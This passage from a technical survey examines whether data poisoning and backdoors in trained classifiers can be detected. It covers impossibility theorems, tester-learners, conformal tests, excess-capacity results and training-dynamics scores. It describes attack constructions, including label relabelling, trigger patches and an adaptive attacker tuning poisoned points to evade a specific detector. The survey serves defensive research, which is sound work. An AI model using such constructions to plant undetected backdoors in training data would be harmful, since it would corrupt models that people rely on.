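| Type 1 | the training set and some clean examples |
| Type 2 | the training set and the exact clean distribution |
| Type 3 | the training set, the clean distribution and the attacker's distribution |

Each type can do at least as well as the one above it. For Type 3, the best method is to compute how likely the training set is under each hypothesis and choose the likelier one. Its error is at least

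½ − ½ρN·TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the clean and attacker's distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An error of 5% therefore requires ρN·TV to be at least 0.9. If the distributions do not overlap, a set with one poisoned example on average already meets this condition.

A Type 2 detector has no information about what the attacker will do. Pichler and colleagues assume only that the attacker's distribution differs greatly from the clean one, with TV at least 1 − β for some small β. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite and β is above zero, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an error below 50%. Types 0 and 1 have less information, so the result applies to them too, however many clean examples they have.

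The proof supposes that clean examples come with equal probability from K possible values. The attacker picks a random list of about βK of these values and draws the poisoned examples from it. The list covers only a small part of the K values, so the clean and poisoned distributions differ greatly. But the detector doesn't know the list, so it can't tell draws from the list apart from draws from all K values until a value repeats. As in the birthday problem, the number of draws this takes grows with the square root of the length of the list. With infinitely many values, the list can be so long that repeats almost never occur.

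For finite K, a detector with error α needs at least this many examples:

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/(2α))).

With a million possible values, β = 0.1 and an error of 5%, the first term is −1.15 and the square root is 479.85, which gives 478.7, so the detector needs at least 479 examples. The formula doesn't contain ρ, and this minimum applies even if the attacker supplies every example. Pichler and colleagues give a test that compares the observed frequency of each value with its clean frequency, but for ρ = 3% in the same example, their guarantee requires about 1.2 × 10^16 examples. The true requirement lies somewhere between these two figures.

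There are far more than a million possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows 256^3072 different images. For an error of 10% and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 10^3697 training examples. For the small grey digits of MNIST, the minimum is about 10^942. Of the datasets they compare, only Iris, a table of flower measurements, has a modest minimum, at about 60.

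A harmful attack on CIFAR-10 may still be detectable, because these numbers apply to a detector that has to work for every clean distribution and every attacker's distribution, and the attack in the proof does no damage. Until values repeat, its poisoned set is statistically the same as a clean one, so a model trained on it behaves like a model trained on clean data. The theorem rules out a guarantee of detecting every change, harmful or not. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in specific settings. They also observe that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they raise false alarms on clean ones. A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, as the two-worlds argument shows.

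Pichler and colleagues add a toy example in which the attack does do damage. Points in the plane cluster around (1, 1) for label +1 and around (−1, −1) for label −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The detector multiplies each point by its label and measures the result along one fixed direction. For clean data, this gives normally distributed numbers with mean 1.177, which the detector checks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of a sample with a known distribution. The attacker, who knows the direction, flips the labels of about half of the 150 points. Each flip reverses the sign of the point's number, so the attacker also shifts the point just far enough to restore the original mean. This changes the boundary that a classifier learns from the data, but the test returns a p-value of 0.238, well above the usual 0.05 limit for raising an alarm.

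This was a single run, but the attack leaves the distribution of the numbers unchanged by design, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than on clean data. The detector is weak, however, because it reduces each point to one number. A plot of both coordinates would show the altered points centred about seven standard deviations from the clean points with the same label. The example shows how an adaptive attacker, who knows which detector is in use, can defeat it, but it doesn't show that every Type 2 detector would fail.

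### What the theorem means for label flips

The attacker in the toy example had to move the points as well as flip their labels. Flips alone would have given numbers centred on −1.177, nearly five standard deviations below the expected mean. With half the points affected, the test would have caught them easily.

The same is true whenever every input has one true label and honest annotators make no mistakes. Clean examples then always have the true label and poisoned ones always have a wrong label, so the two distributions do not overlap, β is zero and the lower bound on N is vacuous. A Type 2 detector is given the clean distribution, which includes the true label of every input, so it can compare each example's label with the true one. It fails only if the set contains no poisoned examples, which has probability (1 − ρ)^N, or under 5% for ρ = 3% and 100 examples.

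So flipped labels are hard to detect because a real defender doesn't know the clean distribution, not because of the theorem by Pichler and colleagues. A defender who did know it would already have the classifier that training is meant to produce. In the threshold example, a Type 2 detector would know that the true threshold is 0.50 and would find all 300 flips immediately. A Type 1 detector, which has only some clean examples, faces the two-worlds problem until one of those examples falls between 0.50 and 0.53. Ambiguous inputs make detection harder even for a Type 2 detector, because honest annotators give both labels to the same input and the detector has to compare label frequencies.

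Another theorem in the paper shows when Type 1 detectors, given enough clean examples, can come arbitrarily close to the best Type 3 detector, which has full knowledge. They can do so exactly when it is possible to learn to recognise data from elsewhere using clean data alone. Whether this is realistic for labels depends on how the true labelling rule relates one input to the next. If the rule is a threshold, a few hundred trusted labels are enough to locate it closely. If any labelling of the inputs is possible, a trusted label for one photograph does not help predict the label of the next, so the defender would have to check them all. The tests in the next section work because they assume a restricted kind of rule or input.

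All these limits come from the information available to the detector, so they hold even if it has unlimited computing power. By contrast, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) relies on cryptographic assumptions to show how a backdoor can be hidden from any efficient detector. The attacker in that paper controls the training process rather than the labels.

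### Noise rates that vary with the input

A defender might try only to estimate how often labels are wrong for each kind of input, rather than judge each label. The defender could then use these error rates to decide where to look. The rates are *identifiable* if different sets of rates always produce different distributions of data.

Flip rates are easiest to identify when they depend only on the true class, for example when annotators mislabel 10% of dogs and 5% of cats. Many methods then rely on *anchor points*, inputs whose true label is certain. If every photograph of one breed shows a dog and 10% of them are labeled "cat", the flip rate for dogs is 10%.

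Without anchor points or similar knowledge, even this simple kind of noise can make it impossible to determine the best classifier. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, assumed that the defender knows how common each class is but not the flip rates. They proved that the data then determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common classes. Suppose 80% of photographs show dogs and 70% carry the label "dog". Annotators could have mislabelled 12.5% of the dogs and none of the cats, in which case the best classifier answers "dog" for any type of image that carries that label more than 43.75% of the time. They could also have mislabelled 17.5% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which would raise the cut-off to 51.25%. If blurred images carry the label "dog" 48% of the time, the best classifier would call them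 dogs in the first case and cats in the second. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) likewise concludes that flip rates of this kind cannot be identified without further structural assumptions.

Massart noise, whose rate depends on the input alone, leaves the best classifier unchanged. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that any method that converges to the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges to the best one for the true labels. However, the noisy labels may not be enough to determine the noise rates. If 60% of the labels for a type of image are "dog", the images might be ambiguous and the labels unaltered, or every image might show a dog and 40% of the labels might be wrong.

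If the rate depends on both the input and the true label, anchor points are no longer enough. Im and Grigas (2023) proved this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* with another pair of worlds. Their construction has two anchor points and one ambiguous input, and the two flip rates at any input add up to at most 20%. In one world, the ambiguous input is truly positive 55.6% of the time and 10% of its positive labels flip. In the other, it is truly positive 44.4% of the time and 10% of its negative labels flip. In both worlds, exactly 50% of the labels observed at that input are positive. The anchor points don't help, because the flip rates there need not match the rates at the ambiguous input.

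From this, Im and Grigas derive a limit that holds for any learning method and any number of examples. In the worst case, the method's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least s/16, or 1.25 percentage points for s = 20%. They also show that the excess error of ordinary ERM is at most 3s plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. They call ERM optimal because both limits are proportional to s. But the limits differ by a factor of 48, so another method could still reduce the excess error by a large constant factor.

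Collecting several labels for each input can make the rates identifiable. For a group of similar photographs that share the same flip rates, the defender has three unknowns: the share of dogs in the group, the flip rate for dogs and the flip rate for cats. With two independent labels per photograph, the data give the shares with zero, one and two votes for "dog", but these add up to 100%, so they provide only two independent equations. A third label provides the third equation. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, proved that identifying the rates for individual inputs requires multiple noisy labels unless other assumptions replace them. *InstanT* (2023) restates their result that three informative labels are enough and two are not.

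Other work replaces the extra labels with assumptions about the structure of the errors. *MIND* (2026) assumes that the errors at every input are a mixture of a few basic patterns, each with its own table of flip probabilities. If those tables have full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, the data determine both the tables and the mixture at each input. These patterns may describe fairly well how annotators or models make mistakes, but an attacker has no reason to follow them.

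An attacker can also break the assumptions behind repeated labelling. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a standard model of crowdsourcing is identifiable if at least three annotators label enough of the same data and each one's answers carry information about all the classes. But in this model, annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If two of three annotators agree in advance to label the same dogs as cats, their errors coincide, and the estimated accuracy can be high for both of them and low for the honest annotator.

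## Testing a dataset as a whole

A test of a whole dataset either accepts or rejects it. Acceptance can't mean that nobody changed a label unless the defender knows something beyond the dataset, because a poisoned dataset can be identical to a clean one. The tests below come with proofs that establish exactly what acceptance means, and the meaning is different for each test.

### Testing for bounded noise

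*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* concerns *halfspaces*, classifiers that label an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. An input x is a list of d numbers, v is a list of d weights, and the label is the sign of the weighted sum v·x. The test assumes that the numbers in x are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian inputs), that the true rule is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, and that the noise is Massart noise with flip rates of at most ½ − c, for some fixed c > 0.

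A *tester-learner* either rejects the dataset or accepts it and returns a classifier h. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- *Soundness:* with probability at least 1 − δ, if it accepts, then h disagrees with the observed labels at a rate of at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest disagreement rate of any halfspace.
- *Completeness:* if the data satisfy all the assumptions and there are enough of them, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

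Nobody can test the noise assumption directly, because that would require knowing the flip rate at every input, and no input appears twice in this kind of data. The algorithm instead checks the consequences of the assumption that matter for choosing a halfspace. It first runs an existing learner for Massart noise to get a candidate halfspace v. It then has to show that no other halfspace fits the labels much better, without testing each one.

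Let φ be the share of labels that contradict the candidate. Let D be the share of all examples on which the candidate and a given rival disagree, and D_φ the same share among the contradicting examples. The rival is right on φD_φ of the examples where the candidate is wrong, and wrong on D − φD_φ where the candidate is right. Its net advantage is therefore

2φD_φ − D.

Two halfspaces at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of Gaussian inputs. Under random noise, the contradicting examples are a random sample of the inputs, so D_φ is also θ/π and the rival's advantage is −(1 − 2φ)θ/π. With φ = 30% and θ = 18°, the rival does four percentage points worse.

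The *disagreement test* checks that D and D_φ are close to θ/π for every rival at once. It cuts the space into thin slabs parallel to the candidate's boundary. In each slab it averages products of the features, such as x₁²x₃, and compares the results with the averages for Gaussian inputs. If enough averages match, both shares are within a factor of 1 ± μ of θ/π, give or take ε, whatever the rival. With φ at most ½ − c and μ = c, the rival's advantage is at most

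[(1 − 2c)(1 + c) − (1 − c)]θ/π + 2ε = −2c²θ/π + 2ε,

which never exceeds 2ε.

One step of this argument fails under Massart noise. Wrong labels may be common on some inputs and absent on others, so the contradicting examples no longer look Gaussian, and the disagreement test could reject data that satisfy the assumptions. For those examples, the *spectral test* replaces the disagreement test. It uses the fact that Massart noise can also be generated by flipping labels at the maximum rate everywhere and then restoring some of them. The wrongly labelled inputs are then a Gaussian sample with some points removed. The spectral test checks only that no squared polynomial of the features has a much larger sum over any slab than it would for Gaussian inputs. Squares are never negative, so removing points can only lower these sums, and a sample that passes will still pass after removals. Passing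 the test puts an upper limit on D_φ, which is enough because only a large D_φ helps the rival.

The certificate also holds for the given dataset when the examples are not independent. This matters for poisoning because an attacker who reads the whole dataset before choosing which labels to flip makes the examples dependent on each other.

### What the certificate covers

Soundness is defined in terms of the observed labels. As in the threshold attack, an attacker who can change 3% of the labels could choose a boundary rotated 5.4° from the true one and relabel every input between the two. The rotated halfspace then fits every label, so completeness requires the test to accept the dataset. The returned classifier fits nearly all the observed labels but is wrong about roughly 3% of the inputs.

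In general, h can be wrong about an example only if it contradicts the label or the label is wrong. So if h contradicts a share a of the labels, its true error on the dataset is at most a + ρ. The defender can compute this bound from a budget without running any test. If the test accepts, the defender is also assured that no other halfspace would lower a by more than ε.

Acceptance doesn't prove that the noise is Massart noise either. An attacker might flip every label in a small region that the averages are too coarse to reveal. The certificate would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the labels.

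The running time depends on how much noise the test has to allow. In this table the exponents leave out constants and slower-growing factors:

| Noise | Learning only | Testing and learning |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, limit a fixed distance below ½ | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Massart, limit of exactly ½ | d^(log 1/ε) | d^(1/ε²) |
| Adversarial | d^(1/ε²) | d^(1/ε²) |

The jump in the middle row is easiest to understand when every label flips with probability one half. The labels are then random, and learning is trivial because every classifier has an error of 50%. Testing is hard because the tester must accept random labels and must return a near-optimal classifier whenever it accepts. A defender could therefore use the tester to distinguish random labels from labels that some halfspace predicts slightly better than chance. On random labels, the tester accepts and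 its classifier is right half the time, while on the other data it either rejects or returns a classifier that does better. Earlier work shows that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, need about d^(1/ε²) steps to make this distinction. A separate proof gives a similar bound for all algorithms, assuming that learning with errors, a problem from lattice cryptography, takes nearly exponential time.

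A defender can therefore run the fast test first and turn to a slow method for adversarial noise only if the fast test rejects. But the test is fast only in how its running time grows, and the constants are enormous. As published, the disagreement test for random noise uses products of up to C/μ⁴ features, counting repeats, where C is an unspecified constant of at least 1. For a noise limit of 40%, μ is 0.1, so the longest products have at least 10,000 factors. Even with only ten features, the test then needs at least 10³³ averages per slab. For a limit of 10%, it needs at least eight billion. The theorem shows that an efficient test exists in principle, but nobody could run this version on photographs.

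### Halfspaces with a rare class

A boundary through the origin divides Gaussian inputs into two equal classes, so this test doesn't suit data in which one class is rare. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* allows the boundary to lie anywhere. If γ is the share of inputs in the rarer class, the exponent of d in the running time grows with 1/c² and with a power of log(1/γ) or log(1/ε), whichever is smaller. Raising the noise limit from 10% to 40% reduces c from 0.4 to 0.1 and multiplies the 1/c² factor by 16. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that both kinds of growth are unavoidable. The 1/c² factor comes from the requirement to test, but the dependence on γ applies even without that requirement.

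This algorithm also divides the space into slabs. It checks that each slab contains the expected share of inputs and that low-degree averages match Gaussian ones, and then it examines the labels. If the two classes are +1 and −1, the product h(x)y is 1 when the label y agrees with the candidate h and −1 when it doesn't. If the candidate is the true rule and the noise limit is ½ − c, this product averages at least 2c at every input. The test looks for a squared polynomial that, when used to weight the inputs, brings the average clearly below 2c. If it finds one, it rejects, because the labels disagree with the candidate too often in some part of the space.

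This check could detect an attack that flips most of the labels in one group, as the dachshund attack does. Whether it does depends on how sharply a low-degree polynomial can separate the group from the surrounding data. Any rejection could also occur without poisoning, because image features are rarely Gaussian.

### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

A defender who already has a clean dataset can check whether training on a suspect dataset leads to different predictions. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) propose the *Conformal Separability Test* for this in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. The test builds on conformal prediction, a way to attach error guarantees to a model's predictions without assuming a particular distribution.

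The method first uses a model trained on a given dataset to score how badly a label fits an input. The *conformal p-value* of a new example is the share of examples, including the new one, that score at least as high as it does. If 29 of 999 reference examples do, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. Suppose the new example is *exchangeable* with the reference examples, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Then its p-value is ε or less with probability at most ε. For a new input, the labels with p-values above ε form a *prediction set*, which contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

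To test an input, the algorithm computes two p-values for each label, one from the clean data and one from the suspect data, and keeps the smaller. It then takes the largest of these numbers across all labels. If the result is at most ε, no label is in both prediction sets, and the test raises an alarm. Here is an invented example for a photograph of a dog with a trigger that should produce "cat":

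| Label | Clean data | Suspect data | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| deer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The largest value in the last column is 0.02, so the test raises an alarm at ε = 0.05.

Suppose nobody has poisoned the suspect set. Each prediction set misses the true label with probability at most ε. Esfandiari and colleagues treat the two prediction sets as independent, so both contain the true label with probability at least (1 − ε)². The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% at ε = 0.05.

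The two p-values are unlikely to be independent, because both use the same test example, and a suspect set that is an edited copy of the clean one also shares most of its data. Without assuming independence, the bound rises only slightly, to 2ε, or 10%, because the chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Exchangeability matters more. The test example must come from the same source as both reference sets, and the defender should compute the scores with models trained on other examples, because a network fits its own training data better than new data.

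The bound applies to each input separately, so 10,000 clean inputs could produce about 1,000 false alarms. A verdict on the whole dataset therefore has to depend on the rate of alarms. Esfandiari and colleagues say their theory also limits the rate of missed attacks, but that claim comes from a definition, not from this calculation, which limits only false alarms.

### Is effective poisoning always detectable?

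Esfandiari and colleagues claim that any effective attack is detectable, which follows almost immediately from their definition of "effective". They call an attack effective on an input, at a level r, if it meets two conditions. Under the clean data, the attacker's label has a p-value below r and below that of the true label. Under the suspect data, the attacker's label is the only one with a p-value above r. At ε = r, the clean prediction set therefore excludes the attacker's label and the suspect set contains only that label, so the two sets cannot overlap and the test raises an alarm.

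An attack can succeed without being effective at a useful level. Suppose that "dog" had a p-value of 0.40 under the suspect data instead of 0.02. The model would still favour "cat", as the attacker wants, but "dog" would be in both prediction sets at every ε below 0.40. At ε = 0.40, the false-alarm bound is 64% with independence and 80% without it, so an alarm would mean very little. The dachshund attack could have this result if just over half of the dachshund labels are "cat", because a model may then choose "cat" every time while "dog" remains almost as plausible.

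The experiments show the same gap. Esfandiari and colleagues put a small patch on images from CIFAR-10 and from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and changed their labels. They then ran the test on held-out images, some with the patch and some without. At ε = 0.05 they found:

| Dataset | Images poisoned per epoch | Attack success | Patched images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
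| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

False alarms were far below the bound, and the test caught nearly all patched images once the attack was strong. On GTSRB at 0.01%, however, the attack failed on 12.2% of patched images and the test missed 27.5%. About 1% of the images would have received the attacker's label even without the patch. Even if the misses included all of these images and all the failed attacks, the patch fooled the network on about 14% of the images without raising an alarm.

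The poisoning rates understate how many images were poisoned, because the experimenters chose new images to poison in every epoch. A rate of 0.002% means one CIFAR-10 image per epoch but many over the full training run. Some of the detections were also not caused by poisoning. With no poisoned images, the test still flagged 9.8% of the patched CIFAR-10 images, because no label was plausible for them even under the clean data.

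Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images, without changing their labels, to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, with 1.1% of the data poisoned, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. At ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%. Witches' Brew is harder to notice than a patch, but the experimenters knew which image to examine, which gave the test an important advantage.

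### What the comparison requires

A defender seldom has that knowledge. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so signs of the attack appear on inputs that contain the trigger. FLIP puts no such inputs in the training set, so the defender might not see the trigger until someone uses it on the trained model. An attack that relabels a group, such as dachshunds, is easier to examine because the defender needs only ordinary photographs of that group.

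The defender also needs clean data. In the patch experiments, the suspect set was the clean set with poison added, so a defender who had both could find the changes by comparing the files. The test is more useful when a source was trustworthy in the past and now supplies new examples. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the test needs. Later detectors also need clean data. *SCR* (2026) doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, the target class or even whether an attack took place, but it does require a small set of clean labelled examples.

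### When a model has room for a backdoor

Some learning problems cannot be backdoored, whatever the attacker puts in the dataset. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives a condition for this. Its model has two classes, a true rule that makes no errors, and a learner that uses empirical risk minimization (ERM). The attacker wants the trained model to be accurate on ordinary inputs and wrong on inputs that carry a trigger, so it adds examples with the trigger and a wrong label. The trigger must not change an input's true class.

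The *memorisation capacity* of a family of classifiers measures how much the family can learn beyond the task itself. It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs that never occur in ordinary data and that the family can memorise. The family can memorise a set of groups if, for every way of assigning a label to each group, it contains a classifier that gives those labels and still agrees with the true rule on ordinary data. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

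Suppose a linear classifier reads images in which 100 pixels are always black. The weights on those pixels don't affect predictions for ordinary images, so training can set them to anything. An attacker can brighten one of those pixels in some images of dogs and label the images "cat". A large weight on that pixel then fits the poisoned examples without changing the prediction for any ordinary image. More generally, if the data occupy only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. With enough unused dimensions, even a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker needn't know which dimensions the data use.

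Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor exists if the capacity for inputs with permitted triggers is at least one. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed for language models is nearly constant.

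If the capacity is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed. Linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin have zero capacity when ordinary data fill a solid convex region in every dimension. Any change to the boundary then changes predictions on some ordinary inputs, so a backdoor has to reduce accuracy. For other classifiers, the capacity can be above zero even when ordinary data fill the space. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true rule is a single threshold, and the learner may use rules that switch label up to five times. Each isolated point with a different label uses two switches, so the learner can memorise at least two such points without affecting accuracy on ordinary data.

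Zero capacity doesn't protect against an attacker who accepts some loss of accuracy, or one who relabels ordinary inputs. The threshold attack that moves the boundary from 0.50 to 0.53 needs no spare capacity. The theorems also don't give the capacity of a deep network, although networks that can memorise thousands of random labels clearly have a lot of it.

### Exposing a backdoor through training

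Restricting which classifiers a learner can choose can make a backdoor detectable. Manoj and Blum consider a linear classifier on data whose classes are separated by a margin γ, the distance from the best boundary to the nearest clean input. The defender requires a score of at least +1 for one class and at most −1 for the other, with a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. A trigger that moves an input by at most γ can change its score by at most (1/γ) × γ = 1, but the backdoor needs a change of at least 2, from −1 to +1. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit them all, and the remaining training error reveals a problem. The proof assumes that there are no honest labeling mistakes, because they would also leave training error.

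*Adversarial training* extends the idea to other classifiers. It counts an example as an error if any permitted trigger could make the classifier give a label other than the one in the dataset. The fraction of examples counted as errors is the *robust loss*. The test in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* finds the classifier with the lowest robust loss, accepts the dataset if that loss is at most 2ε, and rejects it otherwise.

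Suppose ε is 1%, half the clean images show dogs, and 3% of the dataset is images of dogs with a trigger and the label "cat". The true rule is wrong on every poisoned example, so its robust loss is 3%. A classifier that answers "cat" whenever the trigger is present does far worse, because adding the trigger to any clean dog image would make it wrong. The lowest robust loss is therefore about 3%, and the test rejects the dataset. If only 1% of the dataset is poisoned, the true rule has a robust loss of 1% and the test accepts. Acceptance here shows that the returned classifier ignores the trigger, but the dataset still contains the poisoned examples.

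The proof assumes that the defender knows the set of possible triggers, for example all changes below a certain size, and can find the lowest robust loss, which can take too long to compute. It also assumes that there is a true rule no permitted trigger can fool, and that the complexity of the robust loss is limited. Manoj and Blum point out that the result does not automatically cover deep networks. When they tried the method on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the poisoned fraction, and classifiers with a low robust training loss also resisted triggers on test images.

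This theorem mostly does not cover attacks that change only labels, because it assumes that everything except the added examples is a clean sample. If dachshunds look quite different from all other dogs, an attacker can relabel every dachshund as a cat and still leave a wide margin between the two classes. Adversarial training would then accept the dataset and return a classifier that labels dachshunds as cats, with or without a trigger.

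### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

The tester-learner can accept poisoned data that look exactly like clean data without breaking its guarantee, because the guarantee does not cover who wrote the labels. The Conformal Separability Test can distinguish such data from clean data because it uses a second dataset, but it may miss a moved threshold if no clean example falls in the relabelled interval. Adversarial training instead relies on an outside assumption that no permitted trigger changes an input's true class. This assumption conflicts with poisoned examples in which a trigger seems to change the class, but not with relabelled dachshunds.

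None of these tests guarantees the universal detection that Pichler and colleagues ruled out. The Conformal Separability Test may miss attacks that leave predictions unchanged, and adversarial training may accept a poisoned set if the resulting model is safe. The tester-learner is guaranteed to accept a dataset only if its inputs are Gaussian, so it may reject a perfectly labelled set of photographs.

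## Scoring each example by its effect on learning

Most methods for finding individual wrong labels train a network on the suspect dataset and give each example a suspicion score. Some scores measure how early and how firmly the network fits the example's label. Others measure how much the trained model depends on the example.

### Why networks fit shared patterns first

In the experiment by Baygorrea and Gomes, a network predicted the true digit in most mislabelled images long before it reproduced their wrong labels. This happens because training adds up the corrections from all examples. Suppose a training set has 100 similar photographs of terriers, ten of them labelled "cat". All 100 affect the weights that respond to terrier features, 90 pushing them towards "dog" and ten towards "cat", so the network soon outputs "dog" for all of them. Learning to output "cat" for one of the ten takes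 longer, because the network has to use details unique to that photograph, and no other photograph affects the corresponding weights.

Near the start of training, a network's outputs change almost linearly with its weights. Let r be the list of differences between labels and outputs, J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and η the step size. With squared loss, one step of gradient descent changes r to

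(I − ηJJᵀ) r.

Each step multiplies the error along a singular direction of J by 1 − ηs², where s is the singular value for that direction. If ηs² is 0.1 for a pattern that many examples share and 0.001 for a detail of one image, then after 50 steps less than 1% of the error remains for the pattern and 95% remains for the detail.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, developed this idea into a theorem with three main conditions:

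- The inputs form K clusters of similar size, and each input lies very close to its cluster's centre. All members of a cluster have the same true class, though a class may contain several clusters.
- Each class corresponds to a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes are at least δ apart. In every cluster, the share of wrong labels is at most δ/8.
- The network has one hidden layer with at least a constant times K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴ units, where C is the matrix of cluster centres and λ measures how well the network can tell them apart. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes only the first layer.

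After a number of steps proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, the network almost certainly assigns every training example its true class, including the mislabelled ones. A wrong label differs from the true one by at most 2, so if no more than δ/8 of a cluster's labels are wrong, they shift its average label by at most 2 × δ/8 = δ/4. The average therefore stays closer to the true class than to any other. With two classes at −1 and 1, the limit is 25% of each cluster. With ten classes, δ is at most 2/9, so the limit is at most 2.8%.

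The theorem holds for any labels an attacker chooses, not just random flips, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit. The dachshund attack exceeds that limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also applies to full-batch training, but Liu and Lu saw the opposite order in that setting, even on MNIST, so a defender can't assume the early phase will occur.

If training continues, the separation disappears. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves this for random flips, two classes and a small convolutional network. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones, so a logistic loss threshold of ln 2 (about 0.69) separates mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. Later, the network uses random details in the images to fit some of the wrong labels, and its test error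 rises to at least half the flip rate, or at least 10% if 20% of labels are flipped. The test inputs reuse random details from the training images, which makes the test harder than one on entirely new inputs.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak observed the same change in a simulation with 400 examples, about 15% of them mislabelled. The losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples were clearly different after 80 steps but overlapped after 4,500.

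### Scores taken from the course of training

The simplest score is the *loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label in the dataset. Another score, the *margin*, is the network's raw output for the highest-scoring other class minus its raw output for the dataset's label, so it is positive when the network scores another class higher.

*Area under the margin* averages the margin over all epochs. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, explain that correctly labelled members of a class tend to push the network away from fitting the mislabelled ones. To set a cut-off, the method moves a small share of the examples to an invented class. Those labels are certainly wrong, so their margins indicate what margins to expect from other mislabelled examples in the dataset.

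Other scores use only the predicted class. A defender can count the epochs in which the prediction differs from the given label. Another score, called *late stopping*, is the first epoch in which the two match. A *forgetting* count is the number of times the network predicts the given label in one epoch and a different one in the next.

Here is an invented example with two classes and five epochs:

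| | Easy image, right label | Hard image, right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the given label | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.45, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.95 |
| Loss in epoch 2 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Loss in epoch 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average margin | −3.04 | −0.83 | 0.22 |
| Epochs with a mismatch | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| First match | epoch 1 | epoch 2 | epoch 4 |
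| Times forgotten | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of signed entropy | 1.25 | 0.01 | −0.56 |

By epoch 5, the hard image and the wrong label can no longer be told apart by their loss. The average margin and the number of mismatches still separate them because both include the earlier epochs. Forgetting is misleading here because the network learns the wrong label late and then keeps it.

The last row combines the prediction with its *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, which is high when the network is unsure. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that entropy falls steadily for most correctly labelled medical images and stays high for mislabelled ones. It also stays high for hard images with correct labels. In the table, entropy alone adds up to 2.73 for the hard image and 2.31 for the mislabelled one, so the hard image would wrongly look more suspect.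 Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore count entropy as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, and add the values over all epochs.

This correction has its own weakness, because it gives the least weight to the clearest contradictions. When the network predicts a different label from the given one with 60% confidence, the prediction contributes −0.67 to the sum, but at 99% confidence it contributes only −0.06.

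### Which scores work under which noise

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares many such scores in 17 settings. Each detector flags exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels and is scored on the percentage of wrong labels it misses. The same percentage of its flags are false alarms, because it flags one correct label for every wrong label it misses.

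In the table below, symmetric noise spreads a class's errors over all other classes, and paired noise sends them all to one other class. CIFAR-10N relabels CIFAR-10 using three human annotators per image. One version takes the majority vote, and the "worst" version uses a wrong label if any annotator gave one.

| Data and noise | Wrong labels | Final loss | Average margin | Mismatch count | Margin of averaged probabilities |
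|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
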